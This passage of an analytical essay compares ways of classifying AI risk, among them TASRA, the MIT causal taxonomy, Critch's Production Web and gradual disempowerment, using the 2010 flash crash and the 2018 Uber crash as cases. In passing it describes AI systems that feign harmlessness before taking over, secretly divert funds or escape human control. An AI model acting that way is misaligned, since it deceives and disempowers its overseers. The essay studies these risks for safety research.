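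The group used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* in the trade publication WatersTechnology. The group could instead have arranged a single large sale or managed the selling itself. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly, were among the buyers who absorbed the algorithm's first sales. When trading volume then rose, the algorithm sold even more (CNNMoney, 2010). The trouble spread from futures to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from the shares' value moments before, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000.

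In a statement called *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) took the report to mean that "there was no one culprit". That supports classifying the crash as diffusion of responsibility. But WatersTechnology summarised the same report as concluding that one trader's hedge had triggered the crash. If the mutual fund group was primarily accountable and did not expect its hedge to disrupt the whole market, the harm was bigger than expected. This classification assumes that choosing and setting up an algorithm counts as creating it.

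Between 2:32 and 2:45, the fund's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* in FOW, another trade publication. In the same period, all "fundamental" sellers together, roughly those who were not just trading in and out during the day, sold a net 80,000, so the fund accounted for a large part of the selling but less than half. At 2:45:28, an automatic safety mechanism at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers then began to return and prices recovered, even though the algorithm kept selling until 2:51. Its selling was evidently not enough by itself to push the market down. The pause also helped without anyone first having to work out who was at fault.

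In 2017, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used transaction records from the day of the crash and the three days before it to show that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This fits diffusion of responsibility quite well, since it suggests that firms behaving as usual could still be part of a crash. However, Kirilenko and colleagues also write that somebody rapidly executed a large automated selling program during the crash, so their study does not clear the mutual fund group of responsibility.

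In 2015 US prosecutors brought criminal charges in the case against Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home near Heathrow airport. They charged him with fraud and *spoofing*, which means placing orders one plans to cancel, to mislead other traders. He pleaded guilty to one count of each in November 2016. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016), he admitted placing large orders on one side of the E-Mini market to give a false impression of interest. The Department of Justice, on its page *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, adds that he used an automated trading program and spoofed from at least January 2009 to at least April 2014.

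Sarao's fraud is more certain than its part in the crash. When a judge sentenced him in 2020, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* that authorities said his bogus trades had helped start the crash. BNN Bloomberg, under almost the same headline, wrote only that they may have contributed. His orders cannot have been enough to cause the crash on their own, because he kept up the scheme for more than five years and the market lost a trillion dollars in minutes on only one of those days.

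Suppose, though, that they were the main cause. Sarao used an automated program to cheat people, but his case may still not count as criminal weaponisation, because Critch and Russell ask whether the creators expected a major impact on society before they ask whether the creators intended harm. Sarao probably wanted price movements just large enough to profit from. If he did not expect to disrupt the entire stock market, his case falls under "bigger than expected", along with the leaked hate speech. Under this scheme, someone who plans a small crime and accidentally causes a catastrophe counts as having underestimated the technology, just as a careless researcher would.

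Diffusion of responsibility is probably still the right category, since none of the known contributions seems to have been enough without the others. Sorting by the system's goals would not have helped much, because the selling algorithm did what its user had told it to do. But the case shows that the accuracy of a classification based on accountability depends on the quality of the investigation. Prosecutors charged Sarao almost five years after the crash, so nobody using the scheme in 2010 would have had a reason to consider a criminal category.

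### Recording intent and numbers separately

In TASRA, the creators' intentions matter only if one group is accountable. If four companies race each other, the case comes under diffusion of responsibility whether or not they know the danger. Critch and Russell deliberately designed this category as a hedge in case the other five are not exhaustive, because when several AI systems are involved and their makers had different aims, there may be no well-defined "creator's intent". Other writers treat intent, the number of parties, or both as separate dimensions, so that someone classifying a case can record one without first settling the other. Most of them also allow the AI itself to be a cause.

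*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) is an early version. It classifies AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by the cause. The cause is external if someone acted on purpose, someone made a mistake or something in the environment interfered. It is internal if the system changed itself. The two stages and four causes make eight pathways. For example, a janitor who sabotages a system in the laboratory acts on purpose before deployment. If a cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps a deployed system friendly, the cause is environmental. If an AI pretends to be harmless for years and then takes over, the cause is internal.

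Yampolskiy thought deliberately malevolent design was the most important problem, since a malicious designer can include every other kind of unsafe feature. Critch and Russell object that his grid is not exhaustive, because it presumes that the creators of a system share a single intention. The criticism seems fair, since Yampolskiy observes that a group of AIs may become dangerous even if each of them is safe, but his grid has no category for this. He mentions it among the ways a system goes wrong independently.

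Turchin and Denkenberger provide that place in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Their table sorts risks by the power of the AI and the kind of agency involved. The AI's power ranges from that of today's specialised tools to that of a system that has taken over the Earth, or even the galaxy. Agency can belong to humans, the AI, both together, many agents or nobody. They divide human agency into error, terror and calculated risk-taking. Calculated risk-taking is typical of company owners who put profit before safety, and resembles wilful indifference in TASRA. They place arms races under many agents, and argue that regulating any one agent cannot prevent them, but measures that affect the whole of society may.

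They chose agency as a dimension because it shows where to aim prevention: at scientists, nation states, society as a whole or the AI itself. Filling in the table also led them to risks they thought others had neglected, including bioterrorists who use specialised AI and a newly capable AI that has to fight for its survival. The column for no agency includes a catastrophe that happens because nobody built an AI that could have prevented it.

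Deciding where the agency lies is harder than the table makes it look. Turchin and Denkenberger give the 2018 Uber crash as an example of human error, because the safety driver was not watching the road. They say that accidents usually combine errors at several levels but mostly have one main contributor, and that prevention should concentrate on it. Yet for the same crash, they think the AI clearly needs to get better at recognising pedestrians. Zwetsloot and Dafoe emphasised career and market pressures. All of these descriptions are probably accurate, which suggests that people choose the main contributor partly by what they think is worth fixing.

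### The MIT causal taxonomy

Researchers have applied the causal taxonomy in MIT's AI Risk Repository to more material than any other scheme. Slattery and colleagues classify each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI system caused it), intent and timing, with an "other" option for each. Of the 1,725 risks in the March 2026 version, 1,480 came with enough information to classify. They attribute 42% of these to AI systems and 38% to humans, and put the rest under "other". Intentional and unintentional risks make up 35% each. Most risks (62%) arise after deployment and 13% before it, while the remaining 25% span both stages or have no clear timing.

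These percentages reflect what taxonomy writers discuss, not how likely or serious the risks are, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. The figures have also changed as the collection has grown. According to ITPro's article *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, 51% of the repository's risks were attributed to AI systems and 34% to humans in 2024. Little can be concluded from the difference, particularly since Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent users would classify new risks the same way.

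Because their definition of intent covers any expected outcome, it would group harm that X-corp's managers foresaw with a terrorist attack, whereas TASRA separates the two. Sarao's case is hard to classify under either system. He expected to mislead other traders but probably did not expect the crash, so the answer depends on whether one is classifying the deception or the crash.

The causal taxonomy has no dimension for the number of parties. In the 2025 version of their paper, Slattery and colleagues gave diffusion of responsibility as an example of a category too broad to correspond to narrower ones such as misuse. They created two taxonomies instead of one because of this mismatch. Diffusion of responsibility would presumably go under "other" in the causal taxonomy. For entity, the 2026 definition of "other" explicitly includes risks that arise from the interaction of humans and AI, whereas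 the earlier definition mentioned only other reasons and ambiguity. The new definition is an improvement, but it does not cover an interaction among several companies or several AI systems. The second taxonomy, which sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm, includes "multi-agent risks" as one of 24 subdomains, but only 7% of the frameworks in the repository mention it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks along seven dimensions, including intent and entity. A third dimension, *polarity*, records the number of parties. It separates harm caused by a single agent from harm that arises between several agents and that nobody can trace back to one of them. The other four are whether the AI succeeded at something unwanted or failed at something wanted, whether the causal path is linear, whether the harm reaches people outside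 the activity, and whether the harm is a direct effect or a knock-on one.

Chin pairs most of the dimensions' values with countermeasures. For intentional harm, these include customer identity checks and stronger security. For unintentional harm, they are better accountability and analysis of what caused the failure. For multi-agent risks, Chin proposes mapping how the agents interact. Because the dimensions are independent, someone worried about several AI agents deliberately colluding could combine the measures for intentional and multi-agent harm. TASRA, by contrast, gives no further guidance about intent to a reader who answers no to its first question.

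Adding dimensions to a classification also adds chances to misclassify. Chin classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an intentional risk from humans, with a single agent and a linear path, which is plausible for the typical case. But Chin also classifies the harm as "internalized", meaning that it falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity, even though most victims of a deliberately released pathogen would have had no part in its release.

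### The AI as a cause

The MIT taxonomy allows the AI itself to be the cause of a harm, which makes up for TASRA's neglect of the system's own goals. Of the two trading systems described earlier, one lost a bank's money through a bad forecast and the other by secretly moving funds. If their developer expected both to work well, Critch and Russell would have to put any large-scale harm from either in the same category. Under the MIT taxonomy, both harms have an AI cause, but only the second is intentional, because the second system expected the loss to result from pursuing its goal. Somebody looking for cases that call for defences against an adversary could filter the repository for intentional risks from AI on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website. The filter would also pick up any side effect that a system foresaw, but TASRA offers nothing comparable.

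However, this way of sorting can hide human decisions. The MIT taxonomy gives each risk exactly one value for entity, so an entry marked "AI" cannot also show that the developer had been warned. Carlsmith's deceived developer and the reckless one then become indistinguishable again. Readers can also easily confuse causing a harm with being responsible for it. Slattery and colleagues define entity by whose decision or action caused the risk, but the AI Incident Database, a public collection of real cases that also uses the taxonomy, describes it as the entity responsible for the risk. That wording could help a developer facing a lawsuit shift blame to the AI.

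Chin allows the entity to be a combination of humans and AI, and Turchin and Denkenberger have columns for the relationship between the two, so both schemes can record that a human and a system were involved. But each scheme includes only one overall judgement about intent or agency. A scheme could easily record what the AI was pursuing separately from what its developer expected. This would distinguish reckless developers from deceived ones, as TASRA does, without putting a system that plots against its makers in the same category as an email helper.

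## Sorting by processes that no one controls

Critch and Russell's category of diffusion of responsibility does not explain why many parties with different aims would contribute to the same result. Critch had worked on that question two years before TASRA, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The post describes several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, though no single person, company or machine causes it. A process-based scheme would sort these stories by what kept events moving toward that outcome.

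### A walk to a restaurant

Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP, a process that tends to finish no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people choosing the route at the front can swap places with those following behind, and the group still arrives.

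Critch points out that if someone wants to keep one member of a group from walking to a restaurant, changing the whole group's mind can be easier than persuading that person to split off. He thinks the same may be true of some routes to extinction. Aligning or shutting down one AI system or one company might not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies operate. He therefore treats dangerous robust agent-agnostic processes (RAAPs) as a problem of mechanism design, the field of economics that looks for rules that lead self-interested parties to produce a good result.

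If a process keeps going despite interference, Critch expects to find a control loop behind it. In a simple control loop such as a thermostat, opening a window cools the room, the heating comes on and the temperature recovers. Competition can work similarly. A company that keeps its human managers after its rivals have switched to faster software loses business until it also switches or closes, and either way automation continues to spread. An analyst who has found the loop can predict the general direction of change without knowing which company will do what, and also knows where to intervene. Critch thinks Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk is similar, but that they give little attention to these loops.

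He advises against thinking of a RAAP as an agent, and he does not think all RAAPs are bad. For example, he supports a proposal for market-like competition to supply AI regulation, because he expects it to set up a process that protects society.

### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants. These assistants study a firm's cash flow, workflows and staff relations, then recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies in nearly every industry automate management jobs, sometimes including the chief executive's, and companies that hold back start to fall behind.

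The most automated companies can make deals faster, and they begin to trade with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. New manufacturers with robots that can build almost anything join them, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, with generous pay-offs. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. The companies also supply people with plentiful cheap goods, which makes it very hard to bring an antitrust case against them, because such cases depend on showing harm to consumers.

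Eventually everyone realises that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can stop the companies, which no longer have any reason to keep people happy. They gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

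Critch then tells the story again with different details.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that companies automate first | Management | Software engineering | Management |
| Banks | Companies stop using them | As in 1a | Some automate themselves and win the companies' business |
| Regulators | Lose track of the companies | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies |
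| Ending | Human extinction | Human extinction | Human extinction |

In version 1c, countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose influence. Some people ask their governments to shut the production web down, but the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch's argument rests mainly on comparing the versions. The order in which jobs disappear makes no difference, provided that companies eventually automate both kinds. Nor does it matter whether automated rivals replace the banks or the banks automate themselves, since either way humans no longer manage the money. In every version, competitive pressure to produce increases automation until humans lose control and go extinct. A fourth version shows that the pace does not matter either. Software organisations that bargain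 on their own behalf have deals with almost every major company within 150 days, and early in the second year they start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

This shows that different agents can produce the same ending, at least in stories by a single writer. It is weaker evidence about real economies. Critch suggests that if readers find the stories easy to imagine, it is probably because the market forces in them seem realistic. That may be right, but the stories also assume that governments never agree on common rules. Version 1c is the most informative because regulators do act, but they fail because the companies can do business in a more lenient country. A treaty that included the lenient countries might have changed the ending, so some agents may affect the outcome more than others. Commenters on the post also disagreed about whether the story needs misaligned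 AI systems.

### Two explanations of the same extinction

Critch offers two explanations of what happens in the Production Web. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents destroyed humanity by their combined behaviour, with each playing a significant part but none primarily responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that pressure to increase production led to processes that gradually excluded humans from control and eventually drove them extinct. The agent-focused explanation is very close to what Critch and Russell later called diffusion of responsibility.

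Each explanation suggests its own remedy. Someone who focuses on agents might try to give all of them strong preferences against marginalising or killing humans, while a focus on the process might lead to efforts to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and get companies to cooperate more. Critch describes the two kinds of intervention as valuable, complementary and arguably both necessary. He acknowledges that researchers still have to work out how much pressure is tolerable in a given industry, and what would convince people in that industry that a new arrangement was more cooperative. Until they do, the agent-focused remedy is easier to act on, because a developer can already start training a system to refuse certain orders, but nobody yet knows how much to reduce competition among construction companies, for example.

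A shorter story, the Flash War, applies the same reasoning to weapons. Two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's arsenals, each hoping to deter an attack. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other, human teams watch the output under public orders to retaliate with everything they have. In both versions, one country's system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. Putting humans in charge of the launch does not help, because each country still responds to the other's threats by threatening to retaliate.

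Critch accepts that the Flash War can also be called an accident, and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. In his view, the same event can be both a "harmful accident" and a "harmful RAAP". A process-based scheme can therefore put one event in several categories, whereas the tree in TASRA is meant to give each event a single place. This overlap makes cases harder to count, but it is useful for finding ways to intervene, since engineers can be asked to improve the detector and diplomats to negotiate a way of backing down.

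Critch gives examples of processes but no full list of categories. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer research institute FOKUS, comes closer to one for harm from interactions among AI agents. It works through scenarios about an electricity grid and a welfare system and identifies patterns that arise only when agents interact. Trading agents may herd, which makes energy prices volatile, or collude without an explicit agreement. In the welfare scenario, interacting agents end up scoring citizens implicitly.

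Darius and colleagues also think that a new computer virus may spread much like a new disease, but that the pattern of interactions in a financial collapse probably does not occur in any other field. If so, a process-based scheme might need many categories, and lessons from one would not necessarily help with another.

### Gradual disempowerment

The Production Web is mainly a story about markets. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to culture and government. The title refers to the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. The paper argues that this loss could become permanent through incremental progress in AI, without any AI systems trying to seize power.

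Kulveit and colleagues ask why these institutions serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions have always needed people to function. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society. They call an institution "aligned" if it satisfies what people want, which is broader than the word's usual meaning for AI systems. By that definition, an economy can become misaligned even if every AI system in it follows its instructions.

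#### The economy

Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas, most of them acting out of self-interest, make it possible for a stranger to buy one. They do this because the stranger has money, and most people have money because their work is useful to someone else. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

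Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. AI may be able to do the complex work too. Companies and workers would then have less reason to invest in human skills they expected AI to replace, which would speed up the replacement. Early signs could also be misleading, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

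They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live comfortably on investments or state payments, but they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy.

#### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a kind of evolution, in which ideas, habits and works of art compete to spread. Until now, ideas have needed human minds to spread. An ideology could do terrible harm, but it tended to disappear if it ruined the communities that believed in it. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss could keep an idea in circulation regardless of what it did to people.

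An early and fairly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. The character spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

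Under relative disempowerment in culture, human art might flourish while people have less and less say over what most of the culture is like. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to produce remarkable work and reach wider audiences, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

#### The state

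Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and cooperate with officials. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order. Where this need is weaker, as in countries that live on oil revenue, governments can be less responsive to citizens. If most tax came from AI companies' profits, and AI systems did most of the policing, many more governments could be in that position. They might also be able to predict and prevent protests. Elections could continue without having much effect on what the state did.

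#### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. A government might rescue people from a bad economy, or voters might rescue the government. But the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

Solving the problem in one area can move it to another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they now rely on the state, which no longer relies on them. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains more power over what they think. Each measure could be sensible on its own. This is probably the most original part of the argument, since it explains why the usual checks might fail together.

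Competition is again the loop that makes the process robust in Critch's sense. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose to those that do not, and if a country gives up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose citizens have lost the most influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the AI share of GDP, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps. They write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

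The process may also start before AI systems can work independently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, expects that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams outperform people working without AI, but their work reflects different values, a growing share of important work could move away from human values while humans are still doing part of it.

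### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also includes slow catastrophes, but classifies risks by how the catastrophe comes about. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions, which weaken society's ability to recover until some trigger causes a permanent collapse.

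On the decisive path, harm starts with one superintelligence, reaches every important part of society, and accelerates immediately. On the accumulative path, it starts with many AI systems, spreads through particular clusters of institutions, and gets worse as the separate disruptions interact.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts turn into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

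A scheme based on accountability would probably classify the attack on the grids as weaponisation. Kasirzadeh's category instead focuses on why the attack was so destructive, much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked what had made the slope steep before the avalanche. For decisive risks, she recommends central control of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, and for accumulative risks, a network of bodies that monitor individual sectors and share data, as financial regulators do. She also argues against treating social harms and existential risks as separate subjects, since one may grow into the other.

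Accumulative risk is a looser category than a RAAP. The five kinds of harm in the scenario have different causes, and almost any large shock could have set off the collapse, so there is no single loop to interrupt. Accumulative risk also differs from gradual disempowerment, which does not require a collapse and could happen in a prosperous, orderly society.

### Whether people would fight back

The most detailed criticism of these accounts is Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues include only positive feedback, which reinforces the risk, and leave out negative feedback, which would slow it down. As a result, Jedlička argues, they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without much opposition, which would be historically unusual.

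Workers sometimes resist new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and in 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules to protect its members from AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost work or independence because of it. Political decisions can also redirect a technology, as when the Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between British railway companies over the width of their tracks. Because the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions, a uniform worldwide slide seems unlikely. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which people's expectations of very advanced AI change its development before it arrives.

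These accounts include some corrective feedback, so the charge that they contain only reinforcing feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries, and she expects society to begin with some capacity to correct itself, which then diminishes. Strikes, boycotts, elections and revolutions are forms of negative feedback, and much of *Gradual Disempowerment* is about how AI could weaken them. The charge fits some later work better. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a process that meets no resistance at any step. In its account, institutions come to see human deliberation as inefficient and delegate more to AI, people lose the relevant skills and can no longer contest decisions, and the loss becomes irreversible.

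Jedlička's point is more persuasive as a point about timing. Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance would fail once employers and governments no longer needed people, but say less about why people would not organise earlier, while they were still needed. Jedlička notes that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than those in earlier waves of automation. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, and that if everyone were losing power, everyone would have a very strong reason to stop it.

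However, resistance does not always work. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Differences between countries may not help either. In version 1c of the Production Web, regulation fails because the companies do more business in the countries with the loosest rules.

A discussion beneath *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* shows how hard it is to settle this with historical examples. A reply that appears to be Kulveit's argues that people can keep formal power while losing real power. British customs officers still collect revenue in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how it is used. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. This supports Jedlička's view that such a change would involve serious conflict. But the kings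 lost even though they fought back, which is closer to what Kulveit fears.

In an earlier LessWrong post, *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objected to "complete technological determinism" because it denies agency, and suggested that humanity could become better at acting together. *Gradual Disempowerment* also states that people can currently intervene, so it is better read as a warning about what could happen if they do too little than as a prediction that they will do too little.

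### Category or forecast

Most of Jedlička's criticism concerns how likely these futures are. In the abstract of an earlier talk, *Bomb, Roller Coaster, Tree, and Mistletoe?* (2025), Jedlička argued that neglecting social dynamics makes scenarios "less plausible as forecasts". In the 2026 paper, Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment much as the gradual accounts describe, and that events could follow those accounts for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them.

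A category can be useful even if few cases ever fall into it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which civilisation could fail, counts permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome. It requires both that people have lost meaningful influence and that they permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. If a protest movement restored people's influence, the case would not meet the second condition, and the definition would not need to change.

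Conflict can also be a self-sustaining process. Jedlička suggests that political polarisation over AI could pass a threshold and then reinforce itself, and the Flash War already shows how mutual threats can lead to disaster. A process-based scheme could cover both by adding categories. It would be less suited to a single decision like the Gauge Act, because who decided and what they chose matter a great deal.

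The criticism does affect one part of the category, robustness. Anyone who calls a current trend a RAAP is also predicting that it would continue even if people interfered with it. Suppose that film studios in one country agree to limit their use of AI after a strike. If they keep to the agreement and stay in business, automation in that industry was less robust than it seemed. If they lose their audience to studios abroad without such limits, the label was probably right. Critch's stories cannot show which of these would happen.

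## Sorting by failures of organisations and institutions

An organisational and institutional scheme sorts cases by the chances that companies and regulators missed to prevent harm. It treats each case as a failure of a company or a regulatory arrangement that has an AI system inside it. This suits the many accidents in which one company had several chances to prevent the harm and regulators had a few more, whereas process-based schemes suit cases in which no single company could have changed the outcome.

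Probably the best-documented example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona.

### What the car detected

At about 10 p.m., Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

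The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two before classifying her as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so until the last moments it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It never identified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

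The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking because it was worried about false alarms. By then, avoiding Herzberg would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, and the company had not designed the system to brake hard just to soften a collision. After the delay, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

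The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

### Why the braking was off

Accounts differ on why Uber turned off emergency braking. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Business Insider, citing employees and internal documents, reported that the decision was partly meant to impress Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for around April. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that Khosrowshahi was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit, and that engineers feared an oversensitive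 brake would make their car look worse than competitors' cars.

Both accounts could be true. A car that brakes sharply for no reason makes a poor demonstration, so the official concern about false alarms fits the reports of pressure quite well. The technical reasons are better documented, but the problems seem to have been solvable. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars, worked out with Volvo which system should take priority, and left the Volvo's braking on.

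### What the vision system leaves out

Commentators at first blamed the car's "brittle" vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that the car had detected Herzberg early enough to stop. The NTSB's final report, published nine months after their essay, makes this look too simple, because the car detected something in time but failed to identify it or predict its path. In a later simulation by Uber, improved software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the impact and avoided the crash.

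The perception failure was a real cause, and fixing it would be a real remedy, but it does not explain why nothing else caught the mistake. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. This operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. People are very bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had made this harder about five months earlier by cutting the crew of each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. Uber also knew about jaywalkers and trained its operators to expect them, but it tested software that did not account for them.

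Corbett (2018) reported in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* that a manager in Uber's self-driving unit emailed safety warnings to executives days before the crash.

The NTSB sorted Uber's failings using the four parts of a safety management system, a framework that the US aviation regulator promotes.

| Part | Purpose | What investigators found at Uber |
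|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Set out procedures and responsibilities | The unit had no safety plan, safety division or dedicated safety manager |
| Risk management | Decide which safeguards are necessary | Uber disabled the Volvo's braking without fully replacing it, and removed the second operator |
| Safety assurance | Check that the safeguards work | Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from cameras facing the operators |
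| Safety promotion | Train staff and communicate the rules | Operators did not have to sign the rule against using phones |

An organisational scheme could use these four parts as its categories. None of them is specific to AI, so someone could use them to compare Uber with an airline or a hospital.

Regulators had missed chances too. Arizona did not require an application from companies that tested with a person in the car. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit voluntary safety assessments but did not evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California.

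The NTSB nevertheless gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there, Arizona's weak oversight, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, which it blamed on the company's inadequate safety culture. However, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described the actions of both the driving system and the operator as "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). The NTSB's recommendations fit his description better than the official cause does, since all six went to organisations: Uber, Arizona, the federal agency and an association of state vehicle administrators.

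### The sociotechnical argument

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (Science, 2023) that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. They pointed out that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

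System safety, the branch of engineering that deals with accidents in complex systems, offers a method for this. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe argues that developers cannot make an AI system safe through choices about the model alone, and must also analyse how people will use it and the institutions around it. In the Uber crash, for example, an engineer looking for a broken part would not have found one. The car had no mechanical defect, its driving system reported no sensor failure, and the software held back the brakes as its designers had specified. That design was dangerous because it relied on an operator who was not watching.

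Weidinger and colleagues, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, propose testing at three layers: capability, or what the system does on its own; human interaction, or what happens when people use it; and systemic impact, or its effect on society and institutions once it is widely used. They designed the layers for generative models, but the layers also apply to Uber's car. A capability test could have revealed that the software misclassified a person pushing a bicycle. A test of human interaction could have revealed that operators stopped paying attention after many uneventful trips. At the systemic layer, someone might have studied the effects of dozens of companies testing on public roads under voluntary rules.

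Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, goes further back in the causal chain and sorts structural risks by whether a social condition or an AI system came first, with a third category for feedback loops between the two. One such social condition is the norm among programmers of publishing their work, which could spread an unsafe model to people who cannot judge its flaws. An example of an AI system coming first is a social media algorithm that shifts political opinion. Kilian admits that deciding which came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem.

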